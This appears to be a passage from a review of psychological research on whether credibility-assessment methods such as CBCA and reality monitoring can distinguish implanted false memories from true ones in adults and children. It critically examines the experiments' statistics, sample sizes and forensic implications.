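Other features of the experiment also affected the gap, some in each direction. The real events were about two years more recent than the prank, which should have made them easier to describe. The false event was always the same prank, so the raters may have guessed that the slime stories were false, although they received the transcripts in mixed batches over several weeks. On the other hand, Lindsay's team had asked parents to choose real events that their child might struggle to remember, and the students practised recalling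 the prank but not the real events. It is hard to tell which influences were stronger.

For the full group, the best estimate is a small difference between the two kinds of account, but the result does not show that they score the same. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.6 to 2.2 points. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the upper end is nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Vrij and colleagues put the average difference between adults' true and false statements at 0.55 standard deviations, so the experiment cannot rule out that CBCA detects full false memories as well as it usually detects lies.

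### Adding made-up accounts

The second experiment used recent events and included accounts that the participants knew were invented. In the first session, 76 students in Los Angeles spent 15 seconds on each of 23 tasks, at tables that held materials for 25. The analysis focused on three tasks: putting Play-Doh in an odd-shaped box, sticking pins in a small scarecrow, and taking pictures of unusual animals. Each student did only one of these three.

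A week later, a different experimenter claimed to have watched a video of the session and asked each student to describe some of the tasks, spending about five minutes on each task. After a warm-up, the student described the task they had done, and then one they had not done but which the experimenter spoke of as if they had. If the student remembered nothing about this second task, the experimenter asked them to think about the room and the table, and then insisted that the video showed them doing it. Finally, the experimenter said the team had forgotten to give them the third task and asked them to pretend they had done it.

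One graduate student sorted the transcripts. Nineteen people had a full memory of the suggested task, meaning that they reported remembering it and gave details. Another 32 had a partial memory, meaning that they gave details but did not clearly report remembering it. Participants' ratings of their own memories broadly supported this division. The two raters from the first experiment then scored the 153 accounts in the same way.

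| Group | True | Suggested | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 students | 11.39 | 9.58 | 10.62 |
| Partial memory (32) | 12.02 | 9.59 | 10.88 |
| Full memory (19) | about 10.8 | about 9.6 | about 10.4 |

The last row is an estimate from the two rows above it, because the article gives this group's scores only for individual criteria. Adding up those scores gives slightly different totals of 10.2, 9.4 and 10.3.

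True accounts scored clearly higher than suggested ones, but only just higher than made-up ones (p = .05). Suggested accounts scored lowest even though they were the longest, averaging 428 words, against 405 for true accounts and 363 for made-up ones. CBCA, which is meant to detect invention, was therefore better at identifying people who were mistaken than people who were making things up.

The sincere errors also scored about one point lower than the inventions. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in just one direction. Researchers normally use such a test when they have predicted the direction, and the team had made no prediction for this comparison. On an ordinary two-sided test, p is about .08. Porter also found less detail in the sincere errors than in the inventions, which makes the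 result more believable. However, both experiments always asked for the made-up account last, after the students had practised describing three other tasks. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suspect that this practice raised the scores, and they cite an experiment by Siegfried Sporer in which invented accounts scored about as high as true ones when people had extra time to prepare.

The students who made up accounts were also not lying in the full sense. The experimenter had asked them to pretend and knew they had not done the task, so they had little reason to worry about looking honest. A witness who lies to the police may hold back much more and score lower. The experiment shows only how invention affects the score when there is no motive to deceive.

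The 19 students with full memories showed no significant difference between any two kinds of account. The first experiment had the same result, but with a different pattern of scores. In that experiment, students with full memories gave much richer suggested accounts than students with partial ones. In the second, both groups' suggested accounts averaged about 9.6. The full group scored slightly higher on most criteria, but lower scores on a few others, such as the speaker's own mental state, cancelled this out. The gap between true and suggested accounts was smaller in the full group because its true accounts scored lower, not because its false memories were more convincing.

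Neither experiment firmly established that the gap between true and suggested accounts depends on whether the memory is full or partial. A gap that is significant in one group and not in the other does not show that the size of the gap differs between them, especially when the groups have 32 and 19 members. The direct test of that difference gave p = .06 in the first experiment and was not significant in the second. In both experiments, the true accounts of people with full memories scored slightly higher than their suggested ones.

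Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of CBCA as a forensic tool is "severely constrained". They add that this is not strictly a failure of the method, because its main purpose is to separate truth tellers from liars. The evidence justifies their warning. To identify a full false memory, an expert would need a large and dependable difference in scores, and neither experiment found one. But the experiments, with 21 people in one and 19 in the other, were far too small to show that such memories cannot be told from true ones.

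### Which criteria separated the accounts

The table below gives the average score on each criterion, listed as true / suggested for Experiment 1 and true / suggested / made up for Experiment 2.

| Criterion | Exp. 1, partial (7) | Exp. 1, full (21) | Exp. 2, partial (32) | Exp. 2, full (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logical structure | 1.79 / 0.79 | 1.55 / 1.48 | 1.77 / 0.73 / 1.72 | 1.55 / 0.89 / 1.66 |
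| 2. Unstructured production | 1.07 / 0.57 | 1.26 / 1.21 | 1.75 / 0.80 / 1.67 | 1.50 / 0.95 / 1.45 |
| 3. Quantity of details | 1.57 / 0.64 | 1.47 / 1.24 | 1.59 / 1.03 / 1.51 | 1.47 / 1.18 / 1.37 |
| 4. Contextual embedding | 1.29 / 0.86 | 1.31 / 1.07 | 0.92 / 0.87 / 1.06 | 0.76 / 0.95 / 1.16 |
| 5. Interactions | 0.79 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.53 / 0.24 |
| 6. Conversation | 1.07 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 1.19 | 0.64 / 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.47 / 0.18 |
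| 7. Complications | 0.14 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.66 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.37 |
| 8. Unusual details | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.13 |
| 9. Superfluous details | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.83 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.66 / 0.47 |
| 11. External associations | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.93 / 0.26 | 0.66 / 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| 12. Own mental state | 1.20 / 0.79 | 1.55 / 1.55 | 1.73 / 1.30 / 1.05 | 1.18 / 0.74 / 1.13 |
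| 13. Another's mental state | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 1.09 | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.18 / 0.26 |
| 14. Corrections | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.37 / 0.37 |
| 15. Admitted lack of memory | 1.71 / 1.93 | 1.62 / 1.81 | 1.17 / 1.72 / 0.86 | 1.24 / 1.55 / 0.95 |
| 16. Raising doubts | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.12 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.08 / 0.00 |

Quantity of details is the only criterion on which true accounts scored significantly higher than suggested ones in all four groups, which agrees with Porter's thesis. The differences are small for people with full memories, at 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale that runs to 2, and the team again used one-sided tests. Among the 21 students with full memories of the prank, true accounts also had significantly more contextual embedding and many more related external associations, but in the full group of Experiment 2, suggested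 accounts scored slightly higher on both.

Some inconsistency is likely when a team tests 15 criteria separately in several small groups, because about one test in twenty will come out significant by chance. The raters also often disagreed about single criteria. Kappa, which measures their agreement, averaged 0.45 for true accounts and 0.29 for suggested ones in Experiment 1, and between 0.53 and 0.56 in Experiment 2. Their total scores agreed better, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.81, so the totals are more trustworthy than any row of the table. Disagreement between raters also adds noise that can hide a real difference, which is another reason not to treat the results for the full groups as proof that true and suggested accounts score the same.

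In Experiment 2, the suggested accounts scored lower than the made-up ones on the three general characteristics (logical structure, unstructured production and quantity of details). In the partial group, they scored 2.3 points lower on these three criteria combined, but only 1.3 points lower in total. Someone trying to recall a task she never did may hesitate, guess and contradict herself, while someone allowed to invent can tell an orderly story. That explanation fits the low scores for logical structure, but nobody tested it.

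Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suggest giving criteria such as these more weight. In Experiment 2, this would have helped identify sincere errors but not inventions, which matched the true accounts on all three criteria. It would also have helped little with the slime prank, where the full-memory accounts were nearly as logical and loosely organised as the true ones.

Admitted lack of memory showed the opposite pattern. In Experiment 2, suggested accounts averaged 1.72 on this criterion in the partial group and 1.55 in the full group, significantly higher than the 0.86 and 0.95 for made-up accounts. Suggested accounts also scored higher than true ones in all four groups, but the team reported none of those differences as significant. Raising doubts about one's own testimony followed the same pattern, with much lower scores. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues point out that people with false memories,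 unlike liars, have no motive to hide weaknesses in their recollection.

The interviews probably contributed too. Students mostly had trouble remembering the task they had never done, and the experimenter then pressed them to try harder. A student who began by saying that she could not recall the scarecrow received credit for admitting it, even though she could not recall it because the event had never happened.

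Among the 21 students with full memories of the prank, the true accounts scored 1.24 points higher on the criteria that concern what a person can report. Including spontaneous corrections, admitted gaps and doubts reduced that difference to 0.81. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues did not treat the higher scores for doubts in Experiment 1 as significant, because those scores ran against the prediction. On a two-sided test, both groups' differences would have passed the usual 5% threshold, but not after correcting for the number of criteria tested.

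### Later research on adults

Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically examined whether CBCA could distinguish true events from false ones that the speaker believes. According to a more recent review, *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*, work on CBCA has concentrated on detecting deception. The two experiments with 28 and 51 people remain the main evidence on how adults' implanted memories score under CBCA.

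Reviewers sometimes state the general conclusion more strongly than this evidence allows. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, write that true and false memories can become indistinguishable once a person firmly believes that the suggested event happened. The slime prank results are consistent with this claim, which requires only that some false memories reach this point. Comparing group averages cannot show how many do, because even when two averages are close, some people's false accounts may be much poorer than their true ones while others' are richer.

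The closest later study of adults used a different instrument and had a more favourable result. Short and Bodner (2011), in *Differentiating accounts of actual, suggested and fabricated childhood events*, collected accounts of two real events, one suggested event and one made-up event from each participant. Raters scored them on the Judgment of Memory Characteristics Questionnaire, which assesses the qualities of a memory from the speaker's account. Fourteen of the 34 participants (41%) reported experiencing the suggested event, and the raters classified only the accounts from these fourteen. They tended to classify both the suggested and the made-up events as not experienced, and including the suggested accounts did not lower their accuracy.

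This is evidence that outside raters can sometimes recognise a suggested account as false, though not that they can tell it from a deliberately invented one. The evidence comes from only fourteen people, who had to report that the event happened, which is a looser requirement than remembering it. If several of them only believed in the event, their accounts would have been easier to reject than those of the students who remembered putting slime in their teacher's desk.

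## Do children's accounts of suggested events look credible on the same measures?

The adults in these experiments described their suggested events in at most three interviews. Children in abuse investigations may go through many more conversations, often with people with no training in interviewing. Otgaar, Howe and Bücken describe one such case in *The Development and Correction of Children's False Memories*. In the Wee Care nursery case, which began in New Jersey in 1985, the school wrote to parents and asked them to question their children about possible abuse. Some children later made bizarre claims, and in 1988 a court sentenced a nursery worker, Kelly Michaels, to 47 years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1993 because the interviewers had questioned the children so suggestively that their accounts were unreliable.

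CBCA began with child abuse cases, so it matters a great deal whether it can detect a false story that a child has told several times under suggestive questioning.

### CBCA scores after four suggestive interviews

Erdmann, Volbert and Böhm (2004), in *Children report suggested events even when interviewed in a non‐suggestive manner*, tested this with 67 first-graders. The study was also Katja Erdmann's 2001 dissertation in Berlin. In *Evoking false memories among children*, Erdmann explains that the team picked one real and one fictitious event for each child. All the events, such as an animal bite or a fall from a bicycle, were unpleasant and involved the child's own body and a loss of control.

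In the first four interviews, the interviewers used suggestive techniques to get the children to describe the fictitious event as well as the real one. Experts who did not know which event was real held a fifth interview without any suggestion. In a sixth, a new interviewer told the children that the earlier interviewers had mistakenly asked about things that never happened, and invited them to reconsider which event was real.

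*Die Validität inhaltlicher Glaubhaftigkeitsmerkmale unter suggestiven Bedingungen* (Hänert, 2007), a German dissertation that reviews this research, reports that before any suggestion, 28% of the children said the fictitious event had happened and 69% denied it. By the fourth interview, these proportions had reversed. The initial 28% is plausible, since many children have had a similar accident and some young children agree to false events without pressure. Magnusson et al. (2020) cite an experiment in which 10.9% of five- to seven-year-olds falsely reported a visit to a fire station, even though the interviewers followed a research-based protocol.

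According to Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, six CBCA criteria separated the true accounts from the suggested ones in the first interview, but only four did in the fifth. They take this as a sign that CBCA may be sensitive to the difference. But Erdmann concludes from the same study that hardly any difference in quality remained by the fifth interview.

The counts fit both readings. If the team tested most of the 19 criteria at the usual threshold, about one would have separated the accounts by chance, so four probably reflect some real difference between the groups. But an expert in a criminal case has to judge one child's account, and small average differences on a few criteria help little with that. Five experts in the study tried this, using an interview with the child, a videotape or a transcript. They had difficulty telling the accounts apart, especially recognising the suggested ones.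 They did worst with only transcripts, which CBCA raters normally work from.

Hänert describes an earlier study with a similar result, reported by Lehr in 1995. Four- to six-year-olds watched a clown perform, with one group seeing the whole show. Two others missed some of the episodes, and adults either mentioned these to the children in passing or asked them to describe the episodes as if they had seen them. Total CBCA scores did not distinguish the three groups, although the true accounts contained more reported conversation and more spontaneous corrections than the suggested ones. This is fairly weak evidence against CBCA, because the children described each episode so briefly that few passages could meet any criterion.

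A 2001 study by Niehaus may help explain why suggested accounts can look credible. It compared four groups of children who described a traffic accident. One group had been in an accident, one made one up, one had heard another child tell such a story, and one had heard the story and also had a similar experience of their own. The criteria separated the true accounts very well from the invented ones. But the children who had heard the story met more criteria than those who invented an accident, and the classification was right for only 44% of the accounts in one of these informed groups and 55% in the other. Hearing a story is not the same as suggestion, as Hänert points out, but a suggestive interviewer also gives the child material for a convincing account.

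### When false stories contain more detail than true ones

Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke (2002), in *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, interviewed 16 preschoolers, who were four and a half years old on average, about four events:

- **Ankle (true):** A visitor tripped on her shoelace and sent the child to fetch help. The researchers had staged this for each child.
- **Punishment (true):** The child had recently misbehaved and received a punishment.
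- **Monkey (false):** The child had helped a woman find her lost monkey.
- **Thief (false):** The child had seen a man steal food from the daycare centre.

The first interview was neutral. In the second and third, the interviewer supplied details of each event, said that other children had already talked about it, and praised the answers. Children who still denied an event had to pretend that it had happened and answer questions about it. In the fourth interview, a puppet called Sedrick asked the questions and acted sad if a child denied the event. An unfamiliar adult conducted the fifth interview.

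In the first interview, one child (6%) agreed that the monkey event had happened, and 37% agreed that the thief event had. By the fifth, 81% agreed to the monkey event and 75% to the thief event, about the same as for the true events (81% for the ankle and 94% for the punishment). The children who agreed gave longer and more elaborate accounts of the false events.

| Feature | Ankle (true) | Punishment (true) | Monkey (false) | Thief (false) | Nearest CBCA criterion |
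|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous details per account | 9.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.9 | Quantity of details |
| Time and linking words | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | Contextual embedding, loosely |
| Elaborations, such as adjectives | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | Quantity of details, loosely |
| Aggressive or improbable details | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 2.3 | Unusual details, loosely |
| Spontaneous details that were new | 36% | 41% | 59% | 66% | None |
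| Details repeated from earlier interviews | 50% | 67% | 25% | 30% | None |

Bruck and colleagues counted features that developmental psychologists use to describe how children tell stories, rather than scoring the accounts with CBCA, and these features often match the CBCA criteria poorly. For example, they counted time and linking words such as "then", "because" and "sometimes", whereas contextual embedding requires the child to connect the event to a particular time, place or situation. The clearest match is quantity of details, the criterion that separated true from suggested accounts most reliably in adults. Among these preschoolers, the suggested accounts contained more details than the true ones. Reported conversation also matches a criterion directly, but it was too rare to distinguish true accounts from suggested ones.

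Bruck and colleagues conclude that their results give little if any support for using statement validity assessment to separate young children's true and false accounts. That conclusion goes further than their data allow, because they did not measure several important criteria, including logical structure, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. Their results do show that length and detail are not good reasons to trust a preschooler's account after suggestive questioning.

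The size of the difference is also uncertain. The study had only 16 children, and the interviewers supplied 13 details about each of the other events but only about five about the punishment, which was a simpler story to begin with. The fairest comparison is therefore between the ankle and the monkey, which averaged 9.5 and 13.1 details. Even that gap depends on how the team handled children who denied an event. Denials made up 16% of the data, and the team replaced them with the average for the children who had agreed. When it counted a denial as zero details instead, the ankle averaged 8.9 and the monkey 9.9. Bruck and colleagues preferred the first method because the second produces averages that reflect both how many children agreed and how much they said.

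An unpublished dissertation by Scullin (2001) used more closely matched events. Preschoolers described an ankle injury that either took place in front of them or was only suggested, and Bruck and colleagues report that Scullin found no differences between the true and false accounts. This seems to support the weaker conclusion that suggested accounts can match true ones but do not usually surpass them, though Bruck and colleagues take it as support for their own results.

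In a 1999 experiment by Pezdek and Danelle Hodge with 39 children aged 5 to 12, true accounts contained more detail than false ones. The two false events, the mall and the enema, were the same as in Pezdek's study of teenagers and young adults. Bruck and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting results: their own interviews were more suggestive, and Pezdek and Hodge did not count details that had been part of the suggestion. The second difference probably explains little. In the later interviews by Bruck's team, children used only three or four of the 13 details the interviewer had supplied, and did so about as often for true events as for false ones, so leaving those details out would have shortened both kinds of account by a similar amount. The more suggestive interviews are a likelier reason, along with the greater age of Pezdek and Hodge's children.

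The comparison is also limited as evidence about ordinary testimony, because the interviewers used suggestion when they asked about the true events too. The study therefore compares false accounts with true ones obtained in the same way, not with what a child would tell a neutral interviewer soon after the event.

### How repeated interviews change an account

The misled children in this study took up the interviewer's theme and invented much of the rest, contrary to the common belief that such children just repeat the interviewer's words. The interviewer had told them that the thief left by the back stairs. Few children repeated this, but many made up their own version of the thief's escape. Their accounts became much longer between the neutral first interview and the suggestive second one, but not after that, which contradicts another common belief, that a false story grows each time a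 child tells it. The six children who had already agreed in the first interview that there was a thief gave an average of 3.0 details about the thief, compared with 6.5 about the ankle. In the second interview, the averages were 11.8 for the thief and 9.0 for the ankle.

The accounts stayed the same length, but their content kept changing. About 60% of the spontaneous details in the false accounts were new, compared with about 40% in the true ones. Bruck and colleagues suggest that what a child can add is limited only when the event really happened.

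The limit was loose, however. The researchers had staged the ankle incident, so they could check what the children added to it. They counted only serious errors, such as "I called 9-1-1" or a claim that the child had helped to take the visitor to hospital. These errors made up 25% and 20% of the new details in the second and third interviews, and 45% and 38% in the fourth and fifth. Investigators often justify repeated interviews by saying that a child may remember more each time. With suggestive questions, a larger share of the additions to a true account was false in the later interviews, and a CBCA rater who did not know the facts would give credit for the false details.

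Consistency favoured the true accounts more than any other feature did. Children repeated 50% of their details about the ankle and 67% of those about the punishment from earlier interviews, but only 25% for the monkey and 30% for the thief. CBCA cannot capture this difference because it scores a single statement. Measuring consistency requires comparing transcripts of several interviews, and there is usually no transcript of a child's first conversations with a parent.

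Part of the difference also came from the design. Interviewers asked the same six questions about the punishment each time and supplied the same five details, which made repetition much more likely than for the other events, so the 67% is probably too high. All 16 children had described the ankle incident in the first interview, but only one had described the monkey, so the others had fewer earlier statements about the monkey to repeat. The gap between 50% and 25% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but neither figure is a reliable benchmark.

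Checking for contradictions would not have helped tell true accounts from false ones. A statement counted as a contradiction if the child denied something they had said before, for example by claiming first to have found the monkey alone and later to have found it with friends. Contradictions made up only 5% of details in the third interview and 13% in the fifth, with no difference between true and false events. The false accounts were inconsistent because children kept adding new details, which a reader can easily mistake for a child gradually remembering more.

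Improbable details were more common in the false accounts. By the fifth interview, 83% of the accounts of the thief and 69% of those about the monkey contained at least one aggressive or fantastic detail, compared with 14% for the ankle and 33% for the punishment. One child claimed to have ridden a polar bear to catch the monkey. The researchers had not suggested any details of this kind. But a fantastic detail does not prove that a whole account is false. Constance Dalenberg found that children with the strongest evidence of real abuse made implausible claims more often than children whose abuse was in doubt. Bruck and colleagues question how Dalenberg classified the cases, but they also found such details in some true accounts. They advise against using any of their measures to judge an individual child, because the true and false accounts overlapped too much.

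### Did the children believe what they said?

Some of the children in these studies were probably mistaken, and others were only trying to please the interviewer. Bruck and colleagues measured whether a child agreed that an event had happened, not whether the child believed it, and their interviews gave children reasons to agree. In 40 cases, a child denied a false event and then heard that friends had already talked about it. In 14 of these, the child switched to yes within the same interview. A memory is unlikely to form that quickly, so most of these children were presumably going along with the adult.

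Young children also tend to say yes to questions about things they have never considered. Hänert describes an experiment in which McBrien and Dagenbach repeatedly asked three- and four-year-olds to think about fictitious events. The children later said yes to 27% of these events, but also to 19% of fictitious events they were hearing about for the first time. Repetition increased agreement, but most of the agreement would probably have occurred without it.

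Other results are harder to explain as compliance. In a 1994 study by Ceci and colleagues, an interviewer repeatedly asked children aged three to six to picture fictitious events, and told them it was fine not to remember. By the eleventh session, the three- and four-year-olds agreed that 54% of these events had happened, and the older children agreed to 49%. A different interviewer then explained that the earlier questions had been a mistake, but the rates fell only to 45% and 40%. Ceci and colleagues concluded that children who had repeatedly agreed believed in the events, while those who changed their answers were unsure or knew better.

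The children in Erdmann's study were older, and many also kept to the story. After a break of several weeks, 47% still said that the fictitious event had happened, 17% were unsure and 36% denied it. About a third continued to affirm it after the interviewer had told them about the mistakes. This is good evidence that they were sincere, because agreeing with the adult would now have meant giving up the story. Some of the children who gave it up may also have been sincere, since a child who believed in the event could abandon it to please the new interviewer.

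These beliefs may not last. Huffman, Crossman and Ceci questioned 22 children again after two years and found that agreement with fictitious events had fallen from 22% to 13%. The children took back 75% of their earlier agreements. Some may have stopped believing in the events, and others may never have believed in them.

Erdmann's study shows that a suggested account can score almost as well as a true one on CBCA after several interviews. Its results do not separate children who were convinced the event had happened from those who were complying, so they do not show how a child's sincere false memory scores.

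## Does reality monitoring tell a false memory from a true one?

Johnson and Raye proposed reality monitoring as a theory of how people check their own memories, and tested it mostly on simple material such as word lists. The theory should apply better to sincere errors than to lies, because a person with a false memory has mistaken something imagined for something perceived, which is the error the theory describes.

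A false memory becomes sincere only once it passes the person's own reality monitoring, so an analyst who applies the same criteria is looking for signs that the person missed. *Qualities of the Unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) describes two ways in which the person's check could fail. The memory may contain too few clues to its source, and then the analyst has nothing to find either. Or the person may give the clues too little weight, and then they may appear in the person's description, where a careful reader could notice them.

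### When imagined events resemble real ones

The theory also predicts which imagined events people will mistake for real ones. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) describe an experiment in which people tried to tell words they had imagined from words another person had spoken. The task was harder when they had imagined the words in that person's voice. Finke and his colleagues also expected that people would more easily recognise an image as imagined if it took effort to form.

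*Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences* tested the theory with fruit. Blindfolded participants tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later, they classified 12 fruits as tasted, imagined or new. They were accurate about fruits they had imagined in little detail, but tended to think they had tasted those imagined in rich detail.

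Some false memories contain sensory detail that nobody suggested. In one common laboratory task, people study a list of related words such as "candy", "sugar" and "chocolate", and many later remember the word "sweet", which was not on the list. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that people can even attribute the word to a male or female voice.

Implantation experiments encourage the same confusion through guided imagery, and daily attempts to remember the event probably make it easier to picture. The theory therefore implies that reality monitoring criteria should be least able to detect the most convincing false memories.

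Old events are also a problem for reality monitoring. In 1988 Johnson and her colleagues used the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire (MCQ) to compare memories of real and imagined events. According to Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, the two differed significantly when the events were recent but not when they dated from childhood, and Sporer and Stefanie Sharman later found a similar pattern. Ordinary forgetting removes detail from true memories, so an old one may be no more detailed than something imagined. This kind of analysis is therefore poorly suited to an adult's report of childhood abuse decades earlier.

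### How people rate their own memories

Blandón-Gitlin's team used CBCA to score Los Angeles students' accounts of a true, a suggested and a made-up task. The students also completed the MCQ immediately after describing each task, and the team grouped the 39 answers into Sporer's eight criteria. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, listed as true / suggested / made up.

| Criterion | Partial memory (32) | Full memory (19) |
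|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.41 / 2.19 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 4.24 / 2.72 |
| Sensory information | 3.15 / 2.28 / 2.74 | 2.89 / 2.81 / 2.61 |
| Spatial information | 5.59 / 5.17 / 5.13 | 5.97 / 5.89 / 5.18 |
| Time information | 5.99 / 5.96 / 5.75 | 6.29 / 6.15 / 5.54 |
| Emotion | 3.86 / 3.06 / 3.10 | 3.66 / 3.48 / 2.71 |
| Ease of reconstruction | 2.48 / 1.90 / 2.23 | 2.75 / 2.43 / 2.21 |
| Realism | 3.88 / 3.34 / 2.84 | 4.42 / 4.32 / 3.05 |
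| Cognitive operations | 2.83 / 2.07 / 2.16 | 2.95 / 2.74 / 2.04 |

In the partial group, the true task scored significantly higher than the suggested one on five criteria: clarity, sensory information, spatial information, emotion and ease of reconstruction. But these students had given details of the suggested task without clearly saying that they remembered it, and they rated its clarity at 2.19, lower than the task they knew they had made up. The questionnaire could separate the two tasks because the students had never been fully convinced that they had done the suggested one. An investigator might have learned as much by asking how well they remembered it.

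In the full group, only clarity and ease of reconstruction still distinguished false memories from true ones. True memories were rated almost one point clearer, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify about 65% of the memories correctly, compared with about 80% in the partial group. So a sincere false memory can still seem less clear than a true one to the person who has it, though this result comes from only 19 people and memories a week old.

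For five of the eight criteria, the pattern across the three tasks differed significantly between the partial and full groups. The same students' CBCA scores had not shown such a difference. The difference on the five criteria is not entirely independent evidence, however, because the judge who sorted the transcripts put people in the full group if they reported remembering the suggested task, and such people will naturally rate the memory as clearer.

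The ratings for cognitive operations contradicted the theory, which predicts more traces of thinking in false memories. Both groups gave their highest ratings to the true task. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues suspect that the criterion, as they applied it, did not capture the predicted difference. People also think during real events. A student who remembers wondering why she was sticking pins in a scarecrow is reporting a thought she had during the event, whereas the theory concerns the thinking that goes into constructing an image.

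The team learned little from place and time, since even the made-up task scored above 5 on both. Every task was supposed to have happened in the same session at the same table, so the students knew where and when a task would have happened without remembering it. A witness who invents or imagines an event at her own workplace has the same advantage.

The students also ranked the tasks differently from the CBCA raters. Students with full memories rated the suggested task well above the made-up one for clarity, emotion and realism, while the CBCA raters gave the suggested accounts the lowest average score. The students' ratings probably depended on how strongly they believed their memories. The CBCA raters saw only transcripts, and a student can be convinced of a memory that she describes badly.

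Self-ratings are useful only if the person answers honestly. The experimenter told students who had no memory of the made-up task to answer as well as their memory allowed and not to invent anything, so their low ratings for that task are probably candid. By contrast, the secretary who stole the cash box herself would rate her story about the caretaker 7 out of 7 for clarity. The experimenter could also compare each student's ratings of the made-up task with the same student's ratings of a true event from that session. If a witness rates only her memory of a disputed event, and gives it 4 out of 7, she may have a false memory or may just be cautious about questionnaires.

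### How people describe things they never saw

An analyst who scores the text of an account doesn't have to trust the speaker, but can use only what the speaker puts into words. Researchers have adapted the MCQ for this purpose too. In *Discriminating adults' genuine, imagined, and deceptive accounts*, by Barnier, Sharman and colleagues, trained raters used it to score other people's descriptions of their own childhoods.

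Schooler and colleagues studied how people describe a single object. In their first experiment, 175 students watched slides of a traffic accident. Ninety saw a yield sign at a junction, and the other 85 saw the same scene without the sign and then read a question that mentioned it in passing. Later, 68 of the students who had seen the sign reported seeing it and described it, as did 21 of those who had only read about it.

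The second experiment used a stop sign and tested 177 high school students. Among the students who had not seen the sign, some read a question that placed it at the intersection, while others read one that asked whether the car was the same red as the sign. The table shows how often the descriptions contained each feature. For example, the researchers counted a remark that the answer was "more of an 'immediate' impression" as a mention of the speaker's thoughts.

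| Feature | Yield sign, seen (68) | Yield sign, suggested (21) | Stop sign, seen (46) | Stop sign, suggested by intersection question (39) | Stop sign, suggested by colour question (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory properties of the sign | 41% | 19% | 83% | 49% | 65% |
| Its position | 59% | 52% | 39% | 46% | 42% |
| The speaker's thoughts | 3% | 29% | 0% | 13% | 11% |
| The purpose of the sign | 1% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
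| Hedges such as "I think" | 12% | 38% | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Average length in words | 18.3 | 25.1 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Two of the theory's main predictions held in both experiments. People who had seen the sign were more likely to describe its appearance, and people who had not seen it were more likely to mention their own thoughts. So the wording of a suggested memory still holds some clues to its origin, as the second of Schooler's two explanations predicts. Mentions of the sign's position did not distinguish the two groups' accounts, perhaps because anyone who had seen the slide could say where a sign would have stood.

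The descriptions of signs that people had not seen were also longer. The students who wrote them wrote no more than the others about a building that really was in the slides, so the difference was not because suggestible people write more. Schooler and colleagues suspect that these students noticed that their memories of the sign lacked vividness and made up for it with explanation. The suggested accounts in Los Angeles were also the longest of the three kinds, although they were not significantly longer than the true ones. In both studies, an analyst who treated length as evidence of a real experience would have favoured the false accounts.

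Some of the sensory detail may have come from the suggestion itself. Among those who read the question about colour, 58% described the sign as red, compared with 38% of those who read the question about the intersection. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests a problem for any method that scores sensory detail, because a rater cannot tell a colour the witness saw from one an interviewer mentioned.

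These results have two limitations. Road signs of the same type look much alike, which leaves little room for the odd details someone might remember about a real object. The people who had not seen the yield sign were also somewhat less sure of it, with an average confidence of 2.57 out of 3 against 2.84 for those who had. Schooler and colleagues took confidence into account when they compared the length of the descriptions, but not when they compared hedges, thoughts and sensory detail. Unsure people probably produced many of the hedges, so descriptions by people who firmly remembered a sign they never saw might differ less from true ones.

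There is less evidence on whole events. The result most favourable to outside scoring comes from a small experiment by Short and Bodner, in which raters tended to recognise suggested childhood events as not experienced. This is surprising because Johnson and her colleagues found no significant difference for childhood events. Short and Bodner used cognitive interviews, which prompt people to mentally return to the scene, and these may have drawn out detail from true memories that a questionnaire would miss.

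### Confidence, emotion and style

Speed and confidence, which a listener might expect to reveal a false memory, have done worse. Loftus, Donders and colleagues showed slides of a burglary to 542 participants across two experiments, then gave some of them narratives with false information about four details. When the test offered the false detail, misled participants who chose it did so as quickly and confidently as they gave correct answers from genuine memories. Schooler and colleagues thought that their own participants might have been less confident because the suggestion added an object to the scene instead of replacing one, or because each slide was on screen for 8 seconds instead of the usual 3, which gave people who really saw the sign a better memory of it.

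In 2008, Cara Laney and Elizabeth Loftus tested whether emotion distinguishes true memories from false ones. They used false feedback about students' childhoods to persuade some of them that they had seen their parents fight violently, spent a night in hospital or caught their parents having sex. Other students had true memories of the same events. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on most measures of emotion, and no measure differed enough to help judge a single memory. False feedback can also produce belief without a memory, so some of these students may have had strong feelings about an event they did not remember.

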